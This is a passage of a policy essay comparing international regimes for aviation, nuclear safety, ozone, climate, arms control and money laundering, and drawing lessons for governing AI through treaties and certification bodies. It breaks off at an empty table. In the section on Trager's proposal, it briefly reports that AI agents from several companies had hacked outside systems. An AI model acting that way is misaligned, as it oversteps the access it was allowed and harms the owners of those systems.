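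Barrett's example shows how lower costs can lead countries to make cuts when targets fail to. If the cost of a cut drops from 10 to 2, a country that makes one gains a benefit of 3 and comes out ahead by 1, whatever the others do. No country then has a reason to free ride, and all 100 cut without a treaty. Something similar happened with CFCs once companies had developed substitutes.

Governments did much to bring about the roughly 90% fall in the price of solar electricity since 2010. Germany and other countries paid generous subsidies to early buyers, and China supported its manufacturers. Panels became cheaper as companies made more of them. Kyoto may have helped a little, because European governments adopted some of these policies partly to meet their targets. The subsidies also avoided much of the free-rider problem, because each government expected to gain jobs, exports or energy security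 for itself, even though the cheaper panels benefited everyone.

But a new technology has to displace the old one to reduce emissions, and emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. Cheap solar power does little to cut emissions from cement or long-distance aviation, and a coal plant that is already paid for can remain profitable for decades. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal.

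## How long do international regimes take to build, and do they need a disaster first?

Governments took about a decade to sign a first treaty on aviation, nuclear safeguards, ozone or climate. They usually took much longer to set binding limits or to check that states were keeping their promises. Disasters have sometimes made governments act faster, most clearly after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, but the treaties they signed that year required little of them.

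### Four regimes on one clock

The durations in this table start in the year when governments or scientists had publicly described the problem roughly as a treaty later addressed it.

| | Clock starts | First treaty signed | Treaty in force | Working verification or binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1910 | 9 years (Paris Convention, 1919) | 12 years (1922) | 89 years (ICAO audits, 1999) |
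| Nuclear safeguards | 1945 | 11 years (IAEA statute, 1956) | 12 years (1957) | 27 years (first NPT safeguards agreement, 1972) |
| Ozone | 1974 | 11 years (Vienna Convention, 1985) | 14 years (1988) | 15 years (first CFC limits, 1989) |
| Climate | 1979 | 13 years (UNFCCC, 1992) | 15 years (1994) | 29 years (first Kyoto limits, 2008) |

The starting point for aviation is 1910, when European governments met in Paris but failed to agree on rules for aircraft that crossed borders. For nuclear technology it is Hiroshima, and for ozone it is Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs. For climate it is 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3 °C. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated such an effect in 1896, but he expected people to benefit from it.

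Other starting dates are defensible, and they change the figures a great deal. The wait for the first NPT safeguards agreement falls from 27 years to nine if counted from Kennedy's warning in 1963, and the wait for CFC limits falls from 15 years to four if counted from the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The climate figure falls from 29 years to 20 if counted from 1988, when governments set up the IPCC, and the aviation figure falls from 89 to 55 if counted from the Chicago conference of 1944. Someone could therefore choose dates to show that diplomacy is fast or that it is hopelessly slow. But ozone is the fastest and aviation the slowest on either set of dates.

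The 89-year figure for aviation overstates the delay, because airlines followed common rules for decades before ICAO began its audits. The climate figure makes that regime look better than it is, since the Kyoto limits applied only to some countries and have since lapsed.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine disabled a reactor's automatic shutdown system to run a test. The reactor surged out of control, exploded and released radioactive material for about ten days. Other countries learned of the accident from radiation readings in Sweden, because the Soviet government had not told them. By July, 28 people had died of radiation exposure. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people from the worst-affected areas that year. Experts later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed groups.

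On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev said the Soviet Union was open to wider international rules on notification, assistance and safety. Experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Under the Early Notification Convention, a state must promptly warn others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation to them. The Assistance Convention sets out how states request and provide help.

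Earlier drafting work and a narrow agenda, as well as shock, help explain this speed. The IAEA had discussed emergency assistance since 1958, but little had resulted beyond an agreement among the Nordic countries. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the United States pushed for a treaty on assistance, but the effort produced only two sets of voluntary guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985. The drafters of 1986 took much of their text from those guidelines. Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), adds that governments put off the question of reactor safety, which could have turned into a quarrel about Soviet designs.

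They also agreed to very loose wording. States must give notice of releases that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and the state that had the accident decides whether a release qualifies. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union maintained that the release had not harmed other countries. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the German lawyer Norbert Pelzer concludes that the Soviet Union could probably have stayed silent without breaking the convention. An early draft of the Assistance Convention obliged states to use their "best endeavours" to help, but the final text lets them refuse.

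Pelzer still thinks the conventions were worth having. Before 1986 it was hard to identify any legal duty to report an accident, and many neighbouring countries have since added more detailed agreements of their own. The Assistance Convention was useful as early as 1987, when Brazil invoked it after a radiation accident in Goiânia. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), no country had formally invoked the Notification Convention by then. In 2011 Japan contacted the IAEA about an hour and a half after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, as the convention intended, though it might well have done so anyway.

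Agreement on the safety of the reactors themselves took far longer. Governments regarded licensing power stations as their own business, and in May 1986 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, assured them that he was not proposing safety inspections modelled on safeguards. In 1990, European Community members asked for a conference on nuclear safety, and an expert group met seven times between 1992 and 1994. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and it came into force in October 1996. Its members first reviewed one another's performance in April 1999.

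The Convention on Nuclear Safety binds its members to general duties, such as having a regulator and assessing the safety of their plants. Every three years, each member reports on how it has carried out these duties, and the other members discuss the report at a meeting. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. IAEA officials call it an "incentive convention", meaning it relies on a shared interest in safety and on encouragement from other members. At the 2005 meeting, members concluded that every country present was complying. Japan was a member throughout, and in 2011 the Fukushima accident exposed serious failings in its nuclear regulation.

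The treaty's text did not change even after Fukushima. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring countries to design new plants, and upgrade old ones where they could, so that an accident would not contaminate land for years. Russia and the United States were among those that did not support it, and in February 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Burns thinks governments used their time better by improving technical standards than they would have by renegotiating treaties. He was a senior official of one of the countries that resisted the amendment, but his concern about delay is reasonable, since a new text would have needed approval from two-thirds of the members. Western European governments signed improvements to their compensation treaties in 2004, and these took effect only in 2022.

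### Does agreement need a disaster?

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that an international regime does not need a disaster first. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that at the time of the talks, thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. The few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down. Firm proof that CFCs were to blame for ozone loss came in March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

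The discovery of the ozone hole probably made the limits stricter, but it cannot explain why the talks were already under way. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree on limits. Benedick, who has some reason to stress his own side's foresight, replies that most scientists then saw the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The dates support him. At the Vienna conference in March 1985, governments set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), and British scientists published their discovery two months later.

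The ozone hole also shows the danger of waiting for damage before acting. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect before the ozone suddenly collapsed. American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their software rejected readings so far below model predictions.

Many disasters have produced little international regulation. Three Mile Island led only to guidelines, and the opportunity for an agreement after Hiroshima lasted about a year. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main worldwide treaty on preventing such accidents came nine years later, and only about 20 countries have joined it. Covid-19 killed millions, yet members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its most disputed part for later.

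Even when a disaster brought quick agreement, the agreement often took a long time to become binding. ICAO's members adopted Article 3bis, the ban on attacking civil aircraft, about eight months after the 1983 shooting down of an airliner that prompted it. The ban did not take effect until 1998, because too few states had ratified it.

A disaster seems to help most when it harms several countries, the government responsible has a reason to cooperate, and a draft treaty is ready. After Chernobyl, Gorbachev wanted to repair the Soviet Union's reputation, and the IAEA already had guidelines that could serve as a draft. People who want an AI treaty can write a draft in advance, though they have little control over the other two conditions.

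### How negotiators have saved time

States can first sign a framework treaty, which is easier to agree to, and leave the harder commitments for later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation on ozone but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited eight, and by 2005 it covered more than 90. Governments could start small because they expected to revise the rules as evidence came in. The same method worked less well for climate, where the first protocol came into force 13 years after states signed the framework.

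Another way to speed up rule-making is to treat silence as consent. ICAO does this with its standards, which is a large part of why it can produce a new standard in about two years. By contrast, changes to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea needed active approval from two-thirds of its members, and none of the changes adopted from 1966 onwards ever got it. When governments replaced the treaty in 1974, they let most technical changes take effect automatically unless enough members objected by a deadline.

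States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it is in force. The Early Notification Convention let any signatory do this, although the wait was short anyway because only three states had to join before it took effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55, including countries that produced most of the rich world's emissions, and took more than seven years to enter into force. Provisional application is easy to reverse, however. Iran applied the IAEA's Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

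The quickest way to build an international regime is without a treaty. Leaders of seven rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force by declaration at their 1989 summit to set rules against money laundering, and it issued its first recommendations within a year. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI by resolution in August 2025, and the Dialogue met the following July. Such bodies can publish, advise and embarrass states, but they cannot legally oblige them to do anything.

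### What has to keep up with AI

If we count from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, the table's range of 9 to 13 years would put a first AI treaty between 2032 and 2036. In one sense governments have already beaten that, because the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists it as the first binding treaty on the subject. But a first treaty is an easy milestone to reach, and this one deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law without limiting how capable a model may be.

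Companies release frontier models every few months. Anthropic published a safety assessment covering Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. If a new generation arrived every four months, the Chernobyl conventions would have taken about one generation to negotiate, a typical ICAO standard would take six, and the 11 years before the first ozone treaty would span 33.

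*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this mismatch among the common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. The mismatch is a serious problem for any treaty with a technical threshold in its main text, but it matters less for other treaties, which do not need rewriting each time the technology improves. The Chicago Convention has lasted since the era of propeller airliners because its technical rules are in the annexes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves out detailed standards partly for this reason, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

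Warnings about accidents must be shared within hours, and somebody must be able to suspend a dangerous system within days, as China and the EU did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Tests and thresholds for AI models would need revising every few months, several times faster than ICAO revises its standards. Rules on membership, voting and compensation can take years to agree without much harm, provided that governments do not delay everything else until those rules are settled.

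Verification takes a long time to build and must be ready when the limits take effect, so work on it has to begin first. Inspectors need training, and some instruments have to be installed while a plant is being built, as at Rokkasho. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even superintelligent AI might not dramatically speed up the negotiation of treaties and institutions, so work may have to begin years ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the necessary measures cannot be put in place overnight, and lists steps governments could take now.

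Agreements between fewer parties may also take less time to negotiate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some proposals favour treaties between two states as more feasible in the short term. The nuclear record partly supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT I in two and a half years, but the INF Treaty took six, including a long break after the Soviet side walked out.

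The fast methods all let states opt out, which is a weakness where the stakes are high. ICAO can treat silence as consent partly because a state that dislikes a standard may depart from it, usually with little harm to others. A limit on militarily useful AI would be much less effective if the country it was meant to restrain could opt out by giving notice.

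## Are these cases typical, and how much can they prove?

People cite the treaties on aviation, nuclear technology and climate because they are famous, but they may not be typical of the more than 250,000 treaties that states have made. Researchers who pooled the evidence on a wider range of treaties found no measurable effect outside trade and finance. That is discouraging for anyone proposing a treaty on AI, but the research has weaknesses.

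### Pooling the evidence

A team led by Steven Hoffman, a global health and law scholar at York University in Canada, conducted the largest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically, and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Because these studies measured very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty appears to cut tariffs by 4 points and the standard error is 2 points, the Z-statistic is 2.

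Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. According to Poirier and Hoffman's briefing for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. The briefing suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and expect no penalty for ignoring them.

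The team also compared four ways of holding states to their promises in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as fining states or expelling them from a treaty body, was associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Effects were largest when states signed, much smaller when they ratified and absent when the treaty came into force, according to Hoffman's summary in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Hoffman concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

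Trade may be different because its treaties rest on an exchange. If one country breaks a promise to lower a trade barrier, its partner loses sales and can withdraw a concession in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where a state gains little when another keeps its word.

"Mostly failed" is too strong a conclusion to draw from these numbers. A Z-statistic near zero can mean that a treaty did nothing, or that researchers had too little data to detect its effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. An average can also hide successes, such as the ozone treaty or the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for the NPT. Aviation safety does not clearly belong to any of the six subjects, so the review is a poor guide to treaties that solve coordination problems.

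These studies also face the selection problem that complicates research on the NPT. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this problem can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses of outcomes such as torture and literacy and added one variable to each, membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor. Membership should have made almost no difference to these outcomes, yet it had a statistically significant "effect" in about 34% of the analyses, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly spurious results, including a 43% lower probability of political instability. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

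These results cast doubt on Poirier and Hoffman's finding that the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less child labour. The results cast less doubt on the finding that other treaties had no measurable effect, because selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Human rights treaties may be an exception if the worst governments join for show.

Even the success of trade treaties is in dispute. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. The estimates varied widely in size and significance, and they differed in sign.

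The enforcement result also needs caution, because governments decide which treaties have penalties and may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Still, the result is consistent with the ozone treaty's trade limits and the EU's airline bans, which gave states a reason to comply that the Paris Agreement lacks.

### Do states comply because treaties ask so little?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states keep most of their treaty promises, and that penalties do little to make them comply. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and officials then find it easier to follow an agreed rule than to reargue it. They attributed most failures to comply to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that changes take. They recommended reporting, technical help and discussion, since sanctions are expensive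 and states seldom use them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that a high rate of compliance may show only that treaties require little of states. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a state that breaks a treaty suffers embarrassment equal to 1 unit of gain. That is enough to deter cheating on a shallow treaty if the state would gain only 0.5 units from it. If cheating on a deeper treaty would gain the state 5 units, other members have to add a penalty of more than 4. Treaties without penalties could therefore have excellent compliance records because negotiators kept them shallow.

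Both arguments explain some of what happened in the three regimes. Several African governments have good aviation laws but too few inspectors, and Russia needed foreign money to close its CFC factories. Punishment would not have trained the inspectors or paid for the closures. But Canada left the Kyoto Protocol despite having ample money and capable officials, and Russia's target under the same treaty was about as shallow as a binding target can be. In Hoffman's pooled results, penalties were associated with better outcomes and reporting was not, which supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on this point.

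Later scholars argued over whether treaties constrain states or merely screen them, attracting those that would have complied anyway. They tested this on a commitment that International Monetary Fund members can make not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that the commitment constrained governments, but Jana von Stein attributed much of the apparent effect to screening. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both. Evidence of screening does not disprove a constraint, but screening does make the constraint harder to measure.

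### When inspection itself is dangerous

Armed forces consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Rivals rarely agree to cut their forces together, though doing so could save much of that money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection open enough to reassure one side may also show it how to attack the other.

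In a simplified version of their model, state B promises not to build a weapon and its rival, A, inspects. The numbers are invented. Keeping the deal is worth 20 to B. If B cheats, it spends 1 and has a 10% chance of finishing the weapon before inspectors can catch it. The weapon is worth 60 to B but ends the deal. If B does not finish in time, inspectors catch it with probability *d*, and it loses the deal and gains nothing. Cheating is therefore worth:

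0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (1 − *d*) × 20 − 1 = 23 − 18*d*

B keeps its promise only if this is no more than 20, so inspectors need at least a 17% chance of catching it. If B could work faster and had a 20% chance of finishing in time, inspectors would need about a 44% chance of catching it.

State A also has a temptation, which is to attack B. Suppose it will do so if an attack is worth more than 10 to it. Without inspections an attack is worth 4, and each 10 percentage points added to the chance of detection, *d*, makes it worth 1 more, because inspectors also learn about B's defences. B can then safely accept inspections with up to a 60% chance of detection. If each 10 points added 2 instead, the safe limit would be 30%.

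| | Inspections reveal little else (safe up to 60%) | Inspections reveal a lot (safe up to 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| **B builds slowly (17% needed)** | Deal possible | Deal possible |
| **B builds quickly (44% needed)** | Deal possible | No deal |

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in negotiations between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that took years to build in open dockyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's 1925 promise to help defend it against Germany. This is another reason the Geneva disarmament conference failed, besides the quarrel over security guarantees.

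The trade-off nearly prevented the INF Treaty as well. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but officials in Washington eventually decided they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. The United States then devised a sensor for a missile plant that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then Moscow had also concluded that inspections would embarrass its armed forces more than weaken them.

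Iraq is a less convincing case. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. But the United States invaded even after inspectors with wide access had found no revived nuclear programme.

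The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. This figure shows that the trade-off arose in some very large rivalries, but not how much of the arming it caused. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals also have to want a deal before they can argue about inspectors. The National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia (NIPP, 2026) doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider essential, and complains that Washington overlooks violations to keep talks alive.

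The end of New START partly supports these objections. The United States and Russia had accepted its inspections for nearly a decade, so they had a workable procedure when the treaty expired. But President Putin's refusal to admit American inspectors while Washington was arming Ukraine resembles the trade-off. Relations can also improve unexpectedly. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or from social unrest can make arms control possible, according to its New Books Network page.

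### Weapons that resemble civilian products

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so that fact alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two features: how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Wide use matters because inspections then expose more unrelated secrets. The paper classifies 24 technologies and studies 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time.

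| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with several kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no treaties |

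Inspectors have to enter nuclear plants to check what the plants are for, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no military concerns beyond the nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Space technology became harder to control as it developed. American intelligence could identify early Soviet satellites fairly well, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed, without inspections, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, though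 the superpowers reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

Only five of the 29 episodes fall into the most difficult group. Vaynman and Volpe already knew which negotiations had succeeded when they classified the technologies, and they do not argue that technology alone decides the outcome. Their sample leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test whether states could control the chips that train AI.

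### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons seem to offer a direct comparison between a ban with inspections and one without. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five cases for lessons about AI: these two treaties, the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and related technology.

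The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran a large weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was modelled on the IAEA. Its inspectors make routine visits to chemical plants, investigate allegations and watch states destroy their stocks. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared.

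Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Their cases support this, but biological weapons would have been harder to control even with inspectors. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in small quantities with equipment that medical research also needs. Chemical weapons are usually a battlefield threat only in large amounts, and few military units handle them. However, the chemical industry is huge, and its companies won limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Timing mattered too, since states completed the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, by which time Moscow had already accepted foreign inspectors under other agreements.

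Inspections were not enough in Syria either. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but kept some of its weapons. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons on civilians. Wasil and colleagues emphasize verification, while Hoffman found that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Syria's case makes these positions easier to reconcile, because a violation that inspectors expose may still bring little punishment.

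The biological treaty could still become more useful. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the treaty already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. States would only have to clarify that the duty exists, but even that would probably be difficult in the current political climate.

### What an analogy can prove

Most people who apply this history to AI rely on a few cases, often just one. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

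Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful in three ways even if the two are not closely similar, in reply to critics who often object that they are too different to compare. First, the comparison can provide concepts. For example, one group adapted the idea of nuclear deterrence to describe rivals who hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Second, it can warn about what has failed. Third, it can make radical proposals respectable by showing that governments once took similar ones seriously.

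These functions require different amounts of historical evidence. A concept borrowed from the Cold War can help people describe a rivalry over AI even if deterrence would not work in that rivalry. The Baruch Plan shows that a government can propose international ownership of a dangerous technology, but not that rivals would accept it. A warning depends on knowing why something failed. The Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, so one author can take it as a warning about secrecy and another as a warning about plans that preserve one country's lead.

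Hatz also reports other scholars' cautions that there was only one nuclear age, that nobody can rerun it with a different decision, and that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz's own sample includes only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so it probably overrepresents people who find the comparison useful.

Comparisons within a single regime can reduce the problem of having only one case. Examples include the split between safety rules and routes at Chicago and the ozone treaty's exemption for feedstocks. The two rounds of INF talks also involved the same countries and missiles. The second round succeeded after the inspection plan changed, although by then the Soviet Union also had a new leader. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, but each leaves fewer rival explanations than comparing aviation with climate change.

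The choice of case is harder to correct for. The works in Hatz's review draw on very different nuclear episodes, from physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret before the war to Eisenhower's offer of peaceful technology in 1953, so an author can easily pick one that suits the conclusion. The choice is even wider outside nuclear history. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the best model depends on how AI develops. If AI can cause widespread harm, takes great resources to build and needs hardware that governments can monitor, an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser arrangements of the internet may be enough, and if it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be the better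 guide. Someone who recommends an IAEA for AI has therefore already judged how dangerous and how controllable AI is, and the IAEA's history cannot show whether that judgement is correct.

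## Could AI developers be regulated the way airlines are?

One proposal for AI copies most of the aviation system. An international body would write safety standards and audit how well governments enforce them on their companies, and members would restrict AI trade with any country that failed its audit. This could put pressure on a mid-sized country, but it would have much less influence over the United States and China, where companies develop nearly all frontier models. There are also no agreed tests yet that auditors could use to determine whether a model is safe.

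### How certification would work

The most detailed proposal for regulating AI this way is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It calls for an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. Like the Chicago Convention, the scheme would leave out military systems.

To earn a certificate, a country would have to license the development and release of any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, probably took about 20 times as much. The developer would have to tell its national regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training method, and the developer or an outside group would test the model for dangers. The country would also license the companies that train such models, and data centres with more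 than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers.

Members could refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips or models. The proposal's cleverest feature is an optional rule that makes these restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. This gives each member a reason to enforce the restrictions itself, whereas in the pollution example in the first section, each state would rather leave punishment to the others.

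Suppose country B earns 3 a year from AI trade with a failing country and 10 from AI trade with the other members. If B could ignore the restrictions without penalty, it would keep all 13. If ignoring them costs B its certificate and its trade with members, it keeps only 3, so it does better to enforce them and keep 10. But suppose members that account for 8 of the 10 then leave. B would earn 2 by enforcing the restrictions and 11 by ignoring them (3 from the failing country and 8 from the former members), so it would leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade.

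National regulators would examine the leading companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the companies' secrets. The people who write the standards might still need some of those secrets. If a company learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall tenfold, but the company has good reason not to tell an international committee. The 2023 proposal suggests confidentiality rules like those the IAEA uses for intelligence reports, but says they would not fully solve the problem.

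Trager (2026) updated the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, after a year in which AI agents from several companies had hacked outside systems. He wants leaders to create the body through a summit declaration and thinks it could be running within months. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. According to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. Every member would impose the same duty, so a provider would not lose customers to a laxer rival in another member country.

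Trager expects it to be easy to check whether countries have adopted the standards, because laws are public. But ICAO's audits found that some governments in Western and Central Africa had good aviation laws and little ability to fix known safety problems. So an AI auditor would also have to find out whether the regulator ever refuses a licence.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager's other main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 group of rich countries created at its 1989 summit. The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat* briefly mentioned the task force in a report mostly about the environment.

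FATF issues only recommendations. It published 40 in 1990 and added eight on terrorist financing on 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). ICAO, by contrast, typically takes two years to set a standard. Trager cites the 2001 recommendations as evidence that an AI body could respond quickly to incidents, though governments seldom agree as readily as they did after those attacks.

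FATF evaluates each country's laws and rates how well they work in practice against 11 outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list", which means its government has promised to carry out an action plan by agreed deadlines. FATF visits to check the work before it removes the country from the list. ID-Pal, a company that sells identity checks, counted 22 countries and territories on the list in June 2026. FATF removed four in October, including Bulgaria and Monaco, and added none.

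FATF's "blacklist" of the worst cases contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make banks check dealings with Myanmar more closely.

Grey-listing does not oblige banks to apply extra checks to every customer from the country, but many do more than they have to because a bank that mishandles one client can be fined billions of dollars or lose the partners it needs for dollar payments. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries with weak controls often have other problems that put off investors, so the true effect may be smaller.

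Trager calls FATF particularly effective at changing how states behave, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. But commitment has not always produced working controls. FATF's president said in October that assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

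FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put Russia on either list. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, but did not grey-list it.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. But banks rely on one another to make payments. A bank in Sofia, for example, usually needs an American bank to send dollars abroad, and the American bank can refuse. An AI developer does not need other developers' permission to serve its customers, but it does need chips, so the closest equivalent to the dollar system is the chip supply chain.

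### What a failing country would lose

Suppose a mid-sized country passes a good AI law but gives its regulator a staff of eight. One local company sells a chatbot abroad, and several data centres run on imported chips. Auditors find that the regulator licensed the company's latest model without reading its safety tests. The country goes on a grey list and gets two years to hire and train examiners. Members can still trade with it, though some foreign customers cancel their contracts as a precaution. After two years, the country has hired almost nobody, and members impose the restrictions.

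| | What they lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
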